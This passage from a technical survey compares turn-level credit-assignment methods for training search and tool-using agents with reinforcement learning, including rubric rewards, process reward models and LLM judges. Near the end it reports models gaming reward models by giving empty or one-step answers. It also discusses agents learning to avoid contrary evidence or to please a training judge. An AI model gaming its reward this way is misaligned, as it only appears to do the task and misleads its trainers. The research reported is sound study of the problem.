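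*TIPS* uses the likelihood of the correct answer under a teacher model as the potential, and describes the resulting guidance as policy-invariant. According to *LOTAPO* (Zhu, Wu and Wang, 2026), the teacher is a periodically updated copy of the agent's model. If so, the potential is fixed only between updates, and policy invariance is guaranteed only during those periods.

### TRACE on harder searches

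Tao and colleagues tested their method on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions that agents answer from a fixed collection of documents, and on three benchmarks that use the live web. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B | Four-benchmark average, 4B | BrowseComp-Plus, 30B | Four-benchmark average, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
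| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 29.7 | 28.2 | 39.7 | 33.3 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

GRPO alone raised the score from 7.2 to 30.0, and adding turn credits raised it to 35.6. With both models, ordinary outcome rewards produced about four-fifths of the improvement on BrowseComp-Plus, and turn credits added roughly six points. GiGPO did worse than GRPO, which fits the earlier concern that searching agents seldom return to the same state.

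The choice of formula also mattered. On BrowseComp-Plus, the smaller model scored 32.4 with raw gains, 34.6 with gains divided by the remaining gap, and 35.5 with the log-ratio. These were single training runs, so the difference between the last two could easily be chance. The longest look-ahead tested scored 28.9, below plain GRPO, presumably because it credited turns for progress they contributed little to. Scoring with a checkpoint from step 200 of training instead of the starting model made almost no difference (36.1 against 35.6).

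TRACE allows up to 60 tool calls per attempt, but the attempts in one evaluation log averaged 4.5, so the evidence for very long attempts is thinner than the limit suggests. On the live web, the larger agent scored 12.9 on BrowseComp, far below the 43.4 scored by Tongyi DeepResearch, a system of the same size with a different training recipe.

Two examples from the paper show how individual turns are credited. In a successful attempt, the agent had to find the earlier name of the company InfluxData. Several searches failed before a reworded query returned a page saying that Errplane had become InfluxData. That turn received nearly all the credit. In a failed attempt, the agent had to count how many of three women shared a particular surname. It searched an incomplete page for "Bush", found no matches, and eventually answered 0 instead of 2. That search received a credit of −4.05.

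Tao and colleagues say that this negative credit locates the agent's faulty inference. But the search was a reasonable check and returned an accurate result. The credit was negative because the frozen model, like the agent, treated the missing name as evidence against the correct answer. A turn's credit therefore depends partly on how well the scoring model interprets evidence.

### LOTAPO: delete a turn and see what changes

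IGPO and TRACE compare the transcript before and after a turn, so they can miss evidence that becomes useful only later. Zhu and colleagues start from the finished attempt instead. They replace one search turn and its results with a placeholder, keep everything else, and measure how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls:

$$\Delta_t = \ell(\text{full transcript}) - \ell(\text{transcript without turn } t)$$

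Suppose the answer has a log-probability of −4 before two searches and −1 after them. The two approaches give different rewards depending on how the searches relate to each other:

| What the two searches found | Before-and-after gains | Losses from deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts, both needed for the answer | 0 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| The same sufficient fact twice | 3 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Deletion is better in the first case because it gives credit for the first fact, which was necessary. In the second case, deletion gives neither search any credit, because each makes the other unnecessary. The before-and-after comparison correctly rewards the first search and gives nothing for the repeat. Deletion can also underestimate an early turn when the agent restates its finding later, because the restatement stays in the transcript.

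LOTAPO limits extreme values in the turn signals, normalises the signals across the group and adds them to the GRPO advantage. It discards any signal whose sign changed during normalisation. Otherwise, as described above, a useless turn could earn a positive reward because the average turn was harmful.

On seven question-answering datasets, LOTAPO averaged 32.6% exact matches, 5.3 points more than IGPO in the same comparison. This suggests that looking back from the finished attempt helps, and discarding the reversed signals also helped in the paper's ablations. The result isn't comparable to the 60.2 that Wang and colleagues reported for IGPO, which measures word overlap and comes from agents that used Google Search, while LOTAPO's agents searched a local collection.

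### Long, plural and disputed answers

All of these experiments used questions with short answers. Wang and colleagues say that the need for a correct answer limits use on open-ended tasks. Tao and colleagues doubt that the probability of a reference answer would still measure progress if that answer were long or open-ended.

The longer the reference answer, the less a key finding affects the average log-probability. Suppose that reading the monitoring study raises the log-probability of each of the five tokens that state its main finding by 3. The average rises by 3 if those tokens are the whole answer, but by only 0.015 if they are part of a 1,000-token reference report. A page that shared only the report's style, and so raised every token's log-probability by 0.02, would receive a larger reward. The model also sees the preceding reference text when it predicts each token, so once the report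 has stated the finding, later mentions are easy to predict whether or not the agent found the study.

When a task has several short correct answers, such as "11%", "11 per cent" and "eleven percent", a developer can list them and add up their probabilities. There are too many possible good reports on congestion charges to list. If the reference report is about London, an excellent study of Stockholm may not raise that report's probability, and the reference answer will penalise alternative routes much as a reference trajectory does.

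The problem is worse when the answer is disputed. If the reference answer is that congestion charges cleaned the air, a careful study that found no effect will probably make that conclusion less likely, and the turn that retrieved the study will get negative credit. The same thing happened with the failed search for "Bush", although that question had a right answer. An agent trained this way could learn to avoid evidence against the conclusion it expects to reach.

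*InfoPO*, designed for requests that leave out necessary information, rewards turns whose feedback changes what the agent is likely to do next. This reward doesn't depend on the probability of a known answer. But a misleading newspaper article can change an agent's plans as much as a good study can, so the size of a change is a poor measure of its value.

A language model can already write the missing reference answer when that answer is short. TRACE used one to write training questions and answers from sets of related documents, and each question had to require at least two of the documents. A separate model call then answered each question from the documents without seeing the original answer, and TRACE kept the question only if the two answers matched. This check is useful because each question was built around a specific fact in the documents.

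Two models that independently write reports on congestion charges won't produce matching text. A developer could compare only their conclusions, but both models might make the same mistake, and training would then reward the agent for finding support for it. Even a sound model-written report is only one of many good reports, so using it as a reference would still raise the problems of length and alternative routes.

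Tao and colleagues suggest breaking such tasks into smaller goals that a program can verify. For the congestion report, these goals might be to answer short questions about how much nitrogen dioxide fell, over what period, and how much of the fall came from cleaner engines. TRACE could score progress towards each answer separately. Someone would still have to decide which questions a good report must answer, and find the answers beforehand.

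## Can written criteria take the place of a reference?

A rubric needs less preparation than a set of questions with known answers. It can require the report to cite measured pollution levels without the rubric itself stating them. A language model can then check the finished report against each requirement and check whether each page the agent read helped to meet one.

### Scoring the finished report

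Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, took rubrics, which researchers had mostly used to evaluate models, and made them the reward in training. For each prompt, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria, and a judge model decides which of them the response meets. The reward is a weighted average,

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one, and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. Suppose a congestion report cites measured pollution levels (essential) and gives the date the charge began (optional), but doesn't separate the effect of the charge from that of cleaner engines (important). It scores (1.0 + 0.3)/(1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3) = 0.65.

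In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This version did better overall than the one with fixed weights. Gunjal and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, then tested the model on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which scores responses with rubrics written by physicians.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
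|---|---|
| Judge's rating, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating of similarity to a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Written criteria raised the score by 8.1 points without any reference answer, and basing them on a reference answer added another 3.9. The test uses rubrics, which probably favours models trained on rubrics. Even so, about two-thirds of the total improvement came without a reference answer.

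The models in this experiment wrote a single response and used no tools. For an agent, a rubric score for the report is still an outcome reward, so every turn receives the same score.

### Dr.Credit: rewarding new support

*Dr.Credit* applies the same rubric to the agent's research. The agent's Search tool returns links with short snippets, and its Visit tool returns extracts from chosen pages. After each visit, a judge compares the extracts with each criterion and with a history of the points that earlier pages in the same attempt established for that criterion. It then scores the new support for each criterion as none (0), partial (0.2) or strong (0.5). The visit earns the sum of these scores over all criteria, up to a maximum of 1, and the new points go into the histories.

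Suppose one criterion requires the report to cite measured pollution levels and a second requires it to account for cleaner engines. The monitoring study contains roadside measurements and mentions that the city replaced its buses in the same year. It gives strong new support to the first criterion and partial support to the second, so the visit earns 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The agent then opens a press release that repeats both facts. This visit earns 0 because both are already in the histories.

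A search earns the credit of every later visit to a page it found. If the agent never opens a result, a separate judge reads its snippet and awards 0.1 for each criterion that the snippet clearly supports. The total is again at most 1. The search that found the monitoring study therefore also earns 0.7, however many turns pass before the agent opens the study. TRACE, which credits turns for making a known answer more likely, would reward this search only for progress within the next few turns.

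These credits and the report's score are on different scales, so Dr.Credit normalises them separately before adding them:

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mu^{O}}{\sigma^{O}} + \frac{c_{i,t} - \mu^{c}}{\sigma^{c}}$$

The first term is the GRPO advantage for the report's reward $r_i$. The second compares the credit $c_{i,t}$ of turn $t$ with the credits of all research turns in the group. The turn that writes the report receives only the first term.

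The table shows the result for the attempt in the example, assuming the other attempts' credits have the same mean (0.28) and standard deviation (0.34).

| Turn | Credit | Normalised credit | Total if the report failed (−1) | Total if it succeeded (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for "congestion charge air quality" | 0 | −0.82 | −1.82 | +0.18 |
| Opens a newspaper article | 0 | −0.82 | −1.82 | +0.18 |
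| Searches for roadside measurements | 0.7 | +1.22 | +0.22 | +2.22 |
| Reads the monitoring study | 0.7 | +1.22 | +0.22 | +2.22 |
| Opens the press release | 0 | −0.82 | −1.82 | +0.18 |
| Writes the report | – | – | −1 | +1 |

The search that found the study now has a positive advantage even when the report gets the finding backwards, whereas TurnSight could only reduce that search's penalty. The turn spent on the press release still gets a small positive advantage when the report succeeds, so training still reinforces wasted turns in good attempts, though less strongly than useful ones.

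The credit formula doesn't use the criteria's weights, so strong support for a minor criterion earns as much as strong support for an essential one, unless the judge takes the weight into account. The formula also doesn't limit how much credit one criterion can earn over an attempt, so five pages that each add one partial clue earn 1.0 in total, while a single conclusive page earns 0.5.

*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that avoids the second problem. Part of each turn's reward is $\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$, where $\Phi_t$ is the weighted share of conditions that the agent has met by turn $t$. This part therefore rewards each condition only once, and its rewards telescope as TRACE's one-step credits do. The other part can reward the same condition repeatedly. TRCA's conditions are simpler than those for a report, and a language model writes them for each type of task before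 training. The tests covered ALFWorld, WebShop and short-answer questions.

TRCA's preliminary study shows why such credit could matter early in training. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model attempted several long tasks, 96.5% of attempts failed and 85.6% of groups contained no success, so GRPO could have learned nothing from those groups. Yet human annotators and a language model found that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts had a useful signal, such as being valid or making measurable progress.

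### What the turn-level credit added

The *Dr.Credit* experiments first trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to copy 1,505 research trajectories from a stronger model, GLM-5.2. Reinforcement learning then used 7,149 research queries, each paired with a rubric, with eight attempts per query. The GRPO baseline had the same starting point, data and final reward. The rubric score made up 70% of that reward, and the rest was for citations, format, length and the number of tool calls.

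| Agent | DeepRubric, held out | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | ResearchRubrics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 40.5 | 48.1 | 28.8 | 33.0 | 37.6 |
| After copying trajectories | 59.3 | 69.2 | 40.3 | 40.9 | 52.4 |
| GRPO | 67.4 | 75.4 | 43.2 | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| Dr.Credit | 70.6 | 79.8 | 46.1 | 50.3 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K3, a much larger model, with the same tools | 71.5 | 76.7 | 48.4 | 58.0 | 63.6 |

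Turn-level credit added 3.5 points to GRPO's average and improved the score on all four benchmarks. These results have no error bars, but the consistency makes chance a less likely explanation. Training the agent to copy recorded trajectories had already added 14.8 points, more than both kinds of reinforcement reward together. So although Dr.Credit can score a turn without a recorded run, this agent still needed recorded runs to learn how to do research.

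In ablations on three of the benchmarks, removing the turn-level credit lowered the average by 3.5 points, and removing the outcome advantage from research turns lowered it by 2.3. Removing only the histories, so that the judge scored each page in isolation, lowered it by 3.0. Turn-level credit without histories therefore added only about half a point, which means almost all of its benefit came from distinguishing new support from repeated support.

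Other variants changed which turns received credit. Crediting visits alone averaged 59.7 across all four benchmarks. Passing that credit back to the searches that found the pages raised the average to 60.4, and crediting snippets raised it to 61.7. A version that also passed credit from each turn to all earlier ones, with a discount of 0.95 per turn, fell to 59.9. A link between a search and a page is apparently better evidence that the search helped than the search merely coming earlier.

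Dr.Credit also made the agent faster. With a limit of eight research turns, its reports scored 67.7 on the held-out DeepRubric questions, while GRPO's best score was 66.4, with twelve turns. During training, the average attempt shortened from 13.2 turns in the first 40 steps to 7.8 in the last 40. This helped reduce training time to 63.96 hours, compared with 75.14 for GRPO, even though each attempt needed about 29 extra judgements. However, the judge models ran on separate machines, and the training hours don't include the computing power they used, so Dr.Credit could have used more computing power than GRPO overall.

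A single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, judged both the turns and the finished reports during training and extracted the evidence from web pages. An agent could have learned to score well with this model without getting better at research, but then its advantage should have shrunk under other judges. The paper's appendix lists different judges for three of the benchmarks: DeepSeek-V4-Flash for ResearchQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro for DeepResearchBench and Gemini 2.5 Pro for ResearchRubrics. Dr.Credit led GRPO on these by 4.4, 2.9 and 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 on the DeepRubric questions, for which the appendix lists no judge. The gain therefore does not come only from matching the training judge's preferences, although other language models may share some of them.

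### Scoring stages or pieces of the output

*RubricEM* uses rubrics at a coarser level. Its agent works in four marked stages: planning, research, review and writing the answer. A judge compares several attempts at the same question, writes criteria for each stage and scores each attempt's stages between 0 and 1. A stage's return also includes the scores of later stages:

$$G_k = R_k + \sum_{j>k} \lambda_{k,j} R_j$$

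Here $R_k$ is the score of stage $k$, and $\lambda_{k,j}$ sets how much a later stage $j$ counts. Suppose each later stage counts half ($\lambda_{k,j} = 0.5$). The attempt that found the monitoring study and misread it scores 0.9 for research, 0.4 for review and 0.1 for the answer, so its research return is 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15. The attempt that relied on newspapers scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, for a return of 0.75. The first attempt therefore gets the higher research return, even though its answer scored lower. But all turns in a stage share one advantage, so an agent that found the study and then repeated the search three times would be rewarded equally for all four searches.

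Scoring stages takes fewer model calls, since RubricEM needs one per question to write the criteria and one per attempt to apply them. Reinforcement learning raised the average score of its 8-billion-parameter agent from 49.2 to 55.5. Part of that gain came from a second technique, in which the model also learns to write lessons from finished attempts. In a shorter controlled comparison, scoring stages did better on average than scoring only the answer, and adding the second technique helped further.

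It is unclear whether scoring turns is better than scoring stages. RubricEM and Dr.Credit report averages over different sets of benchmarks, but the sets have three in common. Dr.Credit scored higher on ResearchQA (79.8 against 74.5), RubricEM scored higher on DeepResearchBench (47.8 against 46.1), and both scored 50.3 on ResearchRubrics. They also used different search tools, training data and teacher models, so we can't tell from these scores what effect the credit method had.

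A rubric can also locate faults within a single output. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write web applications and traced each failed criterion to the code that probably caused it. In applications that scored below the group's average, the faulty code received three times the usual weight in the update, and related code received 1.5 times. The model passed 41.25% of tasks on MiniAppBench, 14.4 points more than before reinforcement learning.

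This works well for code because a broken button is usually caused by a faulty line. A report may fail to account for cleaner engines because the agent never ran a particular search, which leaves no turn to penalise. Dr.Credit can't penalise a missing search either, but if another attempt in the group ran that search, it gives the search high credit.

### Where the criteria come from

The easiest way to get a rubric is to ask a language model what a good answer should contain. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, tested how much the model needs to know. They trained the same research agent for 500 steps with several kinds of fixed criteria and averaged its scores on four benchmarks:

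| Criteria | Average |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 54.7 |
| One general prompt for all questions | 54.8 |
| Written for each question from the model's own knowledge | 55.6 |
| Written for each question after a web search | 56.7 |

General criteria had almost no effect on the average, and searching first helped a little. This is plausible, since a model without information about the city replacing its buses that year is unlikely to write a criterion that requires a report to account for it.

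In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) extend the search over several rounds, in which an agent looks for facts, constraints and common errors that should affect how a judge scores the answer. A model turns the agent's findings into yes-or-no criteria, and the reward is the share of criteria that the answer meets. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained on only 1,000 tasks, with rubrics researched by GPT-5, scored 73.7 on ResearchQA and 43.0 on DeepResearchBench. These scores were 3.8 and 3.2 points higher than those of the other models of similar size in their tests.

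The agent can even do the research for its own rubrics. In Mei and colleagues' experiments, the first round of this improved performance on tests of expert knowledge but reduced it on research tasks, and later rounds reversed that decline. Shao and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B, the model they started training from, write and apply the criteria. After 1,000 steps, the agent's average had risen from 53.9 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 when GPT-4.1 and its smaller version wrote and applied them. A stronger model therefore helps, but much of the improvement doesn't require one.

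Criteria written in advance can miss what agents discover during training. Shao and colleagues' main method keeps the initial criteria and adds new ones at each step, after a model compares the latest attempts. If one report on congestion charges shows that traffic moved to other roads, "considers displaced traffic" can become a criterion for all the reports. The model can also write criteria that penalize bad habits, such as copying source text to improve the citation score. To keep the list short, the method drops any added criterion on which all attempts score the same, then keeps only the remaining added criteria with the most varied scores. Using the initial and added criteria together improved average performance by up to two points over the initial ones alone.

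This selection rule suits GRPO, which learns only from differences between attempts. But it drops any new criterion that every report fails, even one that describes their most serious shared weakness. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) selects sets of criteria by how well their scores correlate with the results of whole attempts. It acknowledges that a criterion that separates good attempts from bad ones may be of little use for assigning credit within an attempt. For example, good congestion reports may cite more sources, but this doesn't show which search was worth running.

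*DEEPRUBRIC*, which supplied Dr.Credit's training data, writes the criteria before the research query. It starts with a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and splits it into smaller questions, retrieving documents for each one. The smallest questions become criteria, and a model then writes a query that covers them. A second model checks that the documents support the criteria and that the query asks for what the criteria require. This avoids guessing what a good answer needs, but it works only for questions that the developer invents, so a user's question about congestion charges would still need a rubric written afterwards.

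Even a sensible criterion can have a faulty check. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weekly office report that states a completion rate of 92% when the source data give 78%. A check that only confirms that the report exists would pass it. The paper's system writes a check that recalculates the rate, then tests it on cases that should pass, cases with deliberate errors and near misses. Language models label these cases without seeing the check. The system accepts a repair to the check only if it corrects an error and the check still gets right every case it got right before. It then freezes the checks while the agent uses them.

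For 82.3% and 80.5% of output pairs on two benchmarks of office and tool-use tasks, the frozen checks did not reverse the official grader's ranking. When agents used the checks to revise their work and choose between versions, the share of tasks they passed in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on one benchmark and from 78.4% to 83.7% on the other. Feng and colleagues did not change the agents' models or test the checks as rewards for reinforcement learning. They also didn't measure the accuracy of the labels, so testing could preserve a systematic mistake. Testing also can't reveal a requirement that no model thought of.

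### Is a rubric another kind of reference?

A rubric built from evidence can contain much of a reference answer. DEEPRUBRIC attaches supporting documents to each factual criterion, and Dr.Credit's judge has "trusted evidence" for the criterion when it scores a page. If the criterion includes the finding that nitrogen dioxide fell by 11%, the agent is working towards a known answer, as it was with TRACE. Gunjal and colleagues gained 3.9 points by writing rubrics from reference answers, which also suggests that some of a rubric's value comes from the reference behind it.

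The usual reply is that a rubric fixes requirements and leaves the agent free to choose its actions. This is true of Dr.Credit. Its judge accepts support from any page in any wording, and the agent can reach that page through any search. A reference trajectory would penalise an unfamiliar but successful search, while Dr.Credit rewards it. But freedom to choose a route doesn't guarantee freedom to reach a different conclusion. That depends on how specific the criteria are, as two possible criteria for the congestion report illustrate:

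| What the agent finds | "States that nitrogen dioxide fell by 11% in London" | "Compares pollution measured before and after a charge" |
|---|---|---|
| The expected London study, through an unusual search | Credit | Credit |
| A good study of Stockholm | No credit | Credit |
| A London study that found no change | No credit | Credit |
| Evidence that traffic moved to other roads | No credit | No credit |

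The specific criterion has the same weakness as a reference answer when the evidence is disputed. The general criterion is fairer to the study that found no change, but neither criterion rewards the unexpected finding about traffic. Evolving criteria can reward findings like this.

The *Dr.Credit* results provide some evidence that rubrics do more than pass on a hidden answer. On the held-out DeepRubric questions, Dr.Credit beat GRPO by 1.5 points on factual criteria, which have supporting documents, and by 6.0 points on logical criteria, which cover comparison and reasoning and have no supporting documents. If the agent had mainly been learning to find the documents behind the rubric, it should have gained more on the factual criteria.

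General criteria make the judge's task harder. Any study that compares pollution before and after a charge meets the second criterion in the table, even if it ignores the new buses and so can't show that the charge caused any change. A developer could add a criterion requiring a sound study design, but the judge would then have to work out whether each study's design is sound.

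## Can a trained model or an LLM judge score each turn?

A rubric can require a sound study design, but the scorer needs some knowledge of its own to judge whether a particular study has one. A developer can train a process reward model to score turns or prompt an LLM judge to do it. Both can use the same underlying model, but a process reward model can learn from how thousands of earlier attempts ended, while a prompted judge has only its general training and whatever the developer puts in its prompt.

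### AgentPRM: learning from how attempts ended

Process reward models for mathematics usually predict whether a step is correct, but an agent's action often isn't clearly correct or incorrect. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. An agent that clicks through to the wrong page can go back, so the mistake does little harm. An agent that wants to post a comment may have to leave the page to log in, so a step that looks like a detour can be necessary.

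Their model instead predicts the final score that the agent can expect after an action, which they call promise, and how much the action changed that expectation, which they call progress:

$$\text{promise} = Q(s_t, a_t), \qquad \text{progress} = Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

In the earlier critic example, the search that found the monitoring study raised the predicted chance of an acceptable report from 25% to 70%. That search therefore has a promise of 0.70 and a progress of 0.45.

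Nobody knows these chances, so the training targets have to be estimates. Sampling continuations from every step would provide them at a high cost. Xi and colleagues run 16 complete attempts per task instead, and combine each attempt's final score with the model's current predictions. If $M_t$ is the prediction after turn $t$, and the final score takes the place of the last prediction, the target is

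$$\hat{Q}_t = M_t + \sum_{k \ge 1} \lambda^k \left(M_{t+k} - M_{t+k-1}\right),$$

with $\lambda = 0.95$ and the discount factor left out here for simplicity. In the same example, the prediction rises to 0.80 after the agent reads the study. If the report then fails, the target for the search is 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.10 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.07. If it succeeds, the target is 0.98. Each target is therefore close to the attempt's own final score, however good the search was. The model learns what a search is worth because training fits it to similar searches in many attempts, some of which succeeded and some of which failed.

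The training loss adds the error in promise to the error in progress. Progress is the difference in promise between neighbouring turns, so a model that matched every promise target exactly would also match every progress target. The progress term gives more weight to errors in this difference, which is the quantity needed for a turn-level reward. Removing the term lowered performance on the agent tasks.

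Xi and colleagues mostly used the model to choose actions while the agent worked. In the widest search they tried, the agent kept eight partial attempts, proposed eight next actions for each, and continued with the eight that scored highest. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter agent in WebShop, in BabyAI (a grid world) and in TextCraft (a crafting game):

| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
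|---|---|---|---|
| Copying expert trajectories, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Search guided by a model of final outcomes | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search guided by promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search guided by AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Each test set had only 90 to 100 tasks, so AgentPRM's small lead over promise alone in BabyAI means little, but its lead of more than 20 points in WebShop is unlikely to be due to chance. Xi and colleagues also used AgentPRM as a reward for PPO in BabyAI and TextCraft. Their learning curves show steadier training and better final performance than with the other two reward models.

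The method also beat a model trained on labels from continuation sampling, which needed 1.9 times as many tokens in WebShop and reached 70.5 with the same search. That comparison used a coarse form of continuation sampling, which counts a step as good if any of 16 continuations succeeds. A step with a 25% chance of success would be labeled good 99% of the time.

### DeltaTTG: how much work is left?

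*DeltaTTG* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate how far the agent is from finishing. It collects runs by several models, cuts each run at every turn, and labels each piece with whether the run eventually succeeded and, if it did, how many more tokens the model wrote before it finished. These runs are not reference trajectories, because DeltaTTG never compares the agent's actions with them and it learns from failed runs as well as successful ones.

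Ye and colleagues call the resulting 4-billion-parameter model a progress meter. It stays frozen while the agent trains. A turn makes progress if it lowers the meter's estimate of the number of tokens left. When the meter predicts failure, a large fixed value replaces the estimate.

DeltaTTG uses this progress to divide the attempt's GRPO advantage among its turns, rather than adding it to the reward. In a successful attempt, the turns that lowered the estimate share most of the credit, and in a failed attempt, the turns that raised it share most of the blame. The remaining 20% is spread evenly over all turns. The table applies this to a short version of the congestion task, assuming that the four turns are equally long and that GRPO gives the attempt an advantage of +1 or −1.

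| Turn | Estimated tokens left | Advantage if the report succeeds | Advantage if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the study | 3,000 → 1,800 | +1.48 | −0.20 |
| Repeats the search | 1,800 → 1,800 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Reads the study | 1,800 → 1,000 | +1.05 | −0.20 |
| Writes the report | 1,000 → 0, or the failure cost | +1.27 | −3.40 |

The repeated search now gets much less credit than the useful turns in a good attempt, and the misreading gets nearly all the penalty in a bad one. But as with TurnSight, the search that found the study still can't get a positive advantage when the report fails.

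DeltaTTG raised the average over ALFWorld, a set of questions about scientific papers and the BFCL tool-call benchmark from GRPO's 67.1 to 72.9 with a 4-billion-parameter agent, and from 59.3 to 66.5 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The best competing methods averaged 70.4 and 61.7. An ablation on ALFWorld also gives a fairly clean comparison between a trained scorer and a prompted one, because one version used the meter's underlying model without training it to predict remaining work:

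| What divided the credit | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (GRPO) | 81.4% | 71.9% |
| The untrained meter | 81.4% | 76.1% |
| A meter trained to predict the final score | 85.7% | 83.6% |
| A meter trained to predict success and tokens left | 91.7% | 87.8% |

The untrained model helped only in new rooms, while the two trained meters helped in both settings. Each row comes from one training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

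The gains were smaller on the questions about scientific papers, where the agent searches 16 million biomedical abstracts. The smaller agent answered 67.8% of the original questions correctly when trained with DeltaTTG and 65.1% when trained with GRPO. On reworded versions, the figures were 52.9% and 49.7%.

The number of tokens left is also a doubtful measure of progress on an open-ended task. Suppose the agent discovers that the congestion charge pushed traffic onto other roads. A good report now has to cover those roads, so the estimate of remaining work should go up. DeltaTTG would give this turn the minimum credit if the report succeeded and a large share of the blame if it failed. If the agent decided to leave those roads out, it would appear to make progress.

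### Learning without labels or answers

AgentPRM and DeltaTTG both require data on which attempts succeeded. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) uses neither this data nor human labels for steps. Its model searches solutions to math problems for the first wrong step.

To get a training signal, they put a plus sign after each step of a solution up to some point and a minus sign after the next step. They then look up the probability that a language model assigns to each sign. The score for an error at step $j$ is

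$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+},$$

where $p_t^{+}$ and $p_t^{-}$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. An error at the first step then has a probability of 0.1, one at the second 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and one at the third 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. The remaining 0.22 is the probability that every step is correct. The third step is the likeliest place for the error.

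This procedure is a kind of LLM judge when it is used on one solution at a time. Gadetsky and colleagues improve on it by putting about 13 solutions into one prompt, so that the signs on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. They then train a process reward model, built from the same language model, to pick the error positions that score well together. The trained reward model reads each solution separately.

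The trained model beat the judge on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions with annotated errors. The main score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. The trained model scored 58.3 on grade-school problems, compared with 49.8 for the judge, and 39.8 on Omni-MATH, the hardest set, compared with 26.6. The largest gain in accuracy was on flawed Omni-MATH solutions, where the trained model found 34% of first errors and the judge found 19%.

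Even so, it worked well as a reward. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model using only the unsupervised model's rewards. The trained model averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when training rewarded correct final answers instead.

They also trained a supervised version of the reward model on the same solutions, using the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model learned to exploit this version in fewer than 50 training steps by giving empty or nearly empty answers, which received high rewards. With the unsupervised version, the same model finished training without this collapse. A general-purpose model of the same size exploited both versions, the supervised one after 30 steps and the unsupervised one after about 100. Its failure with the unsupervised version was also milder.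 It wrote one correct opening step and stopped, and the reward model scored examples of this between 0.94 and 0.99.

The difference seems to come from the labels. Gadetsky and colleagues used the unsupervised reward model to label data, then trained another reward model on those labels with ordinary supervised learning. The empty answers disappeared, but the model trained on the new rewards found a different way to exploit them.

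All of this evidence comes from reasoning problems, not agent tasks. The method also assumes that a failed attempt has a first wrong step, but a research agent can run a series of reasonable searches and still write a poor report because none of them found the study that mattered. Language models are probably also better at judging whether algebra is valid than at predicting which search will be useful.

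### Prompting a judge

An LLM judge needs no training data, and a developer can change its criteria by editing its prompt. Turn-level Adjudicated Reinforcement Learning (TARL) uses such a judge to evaluate each turn while a multimodal tool-using agent trains. According to Zhang, TARL did better than strong reinforcement-learning baselines on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools and talk to simulated users. Zhang also describes a hybrid that uses judges and programmed checks where each is most reliable. The hybrid did significantly better than either kind of reward alone.

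Other results are weaker. Wei and colleagues' judge added only 1.5 points, even with the correct answer in its prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements didn't help consistently in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, got a slightly negative result. In their system, an 8-billion-parameter model invents a task, plays the user, makes up the tools' responses and scores the finished attempt as −1, 0 or 1. In one experiment, they also had the model that was simulating the user or the tool score each turn, and used these scores in place of the usual GRPO advantage. They tested a 4-billion-parameter agent on BFCL:

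| Training | Single-turn, "Non-Live" | Single-turn, "Live" | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.77 | 82.16 | 32.12 |
| One score per attempt | 88.96 | 81.35 | 35.62 |
| One score per turn | 88.31 | 81.94 | 33.00 |

Turn-level scores removed most of the improvement on multi-turn tasks, where they should have helped most. The drop could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the 35.62 result runs from 32.38 to 39.00.

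Tang and colleagues blame their formula, which they call naïve. It turned a turn's score $r_t$ into an advantage as follows:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} (r_t+1)/2 & \text{if } r_t \ge 0 \\ (r_t-1)/2 & \text{if } r_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

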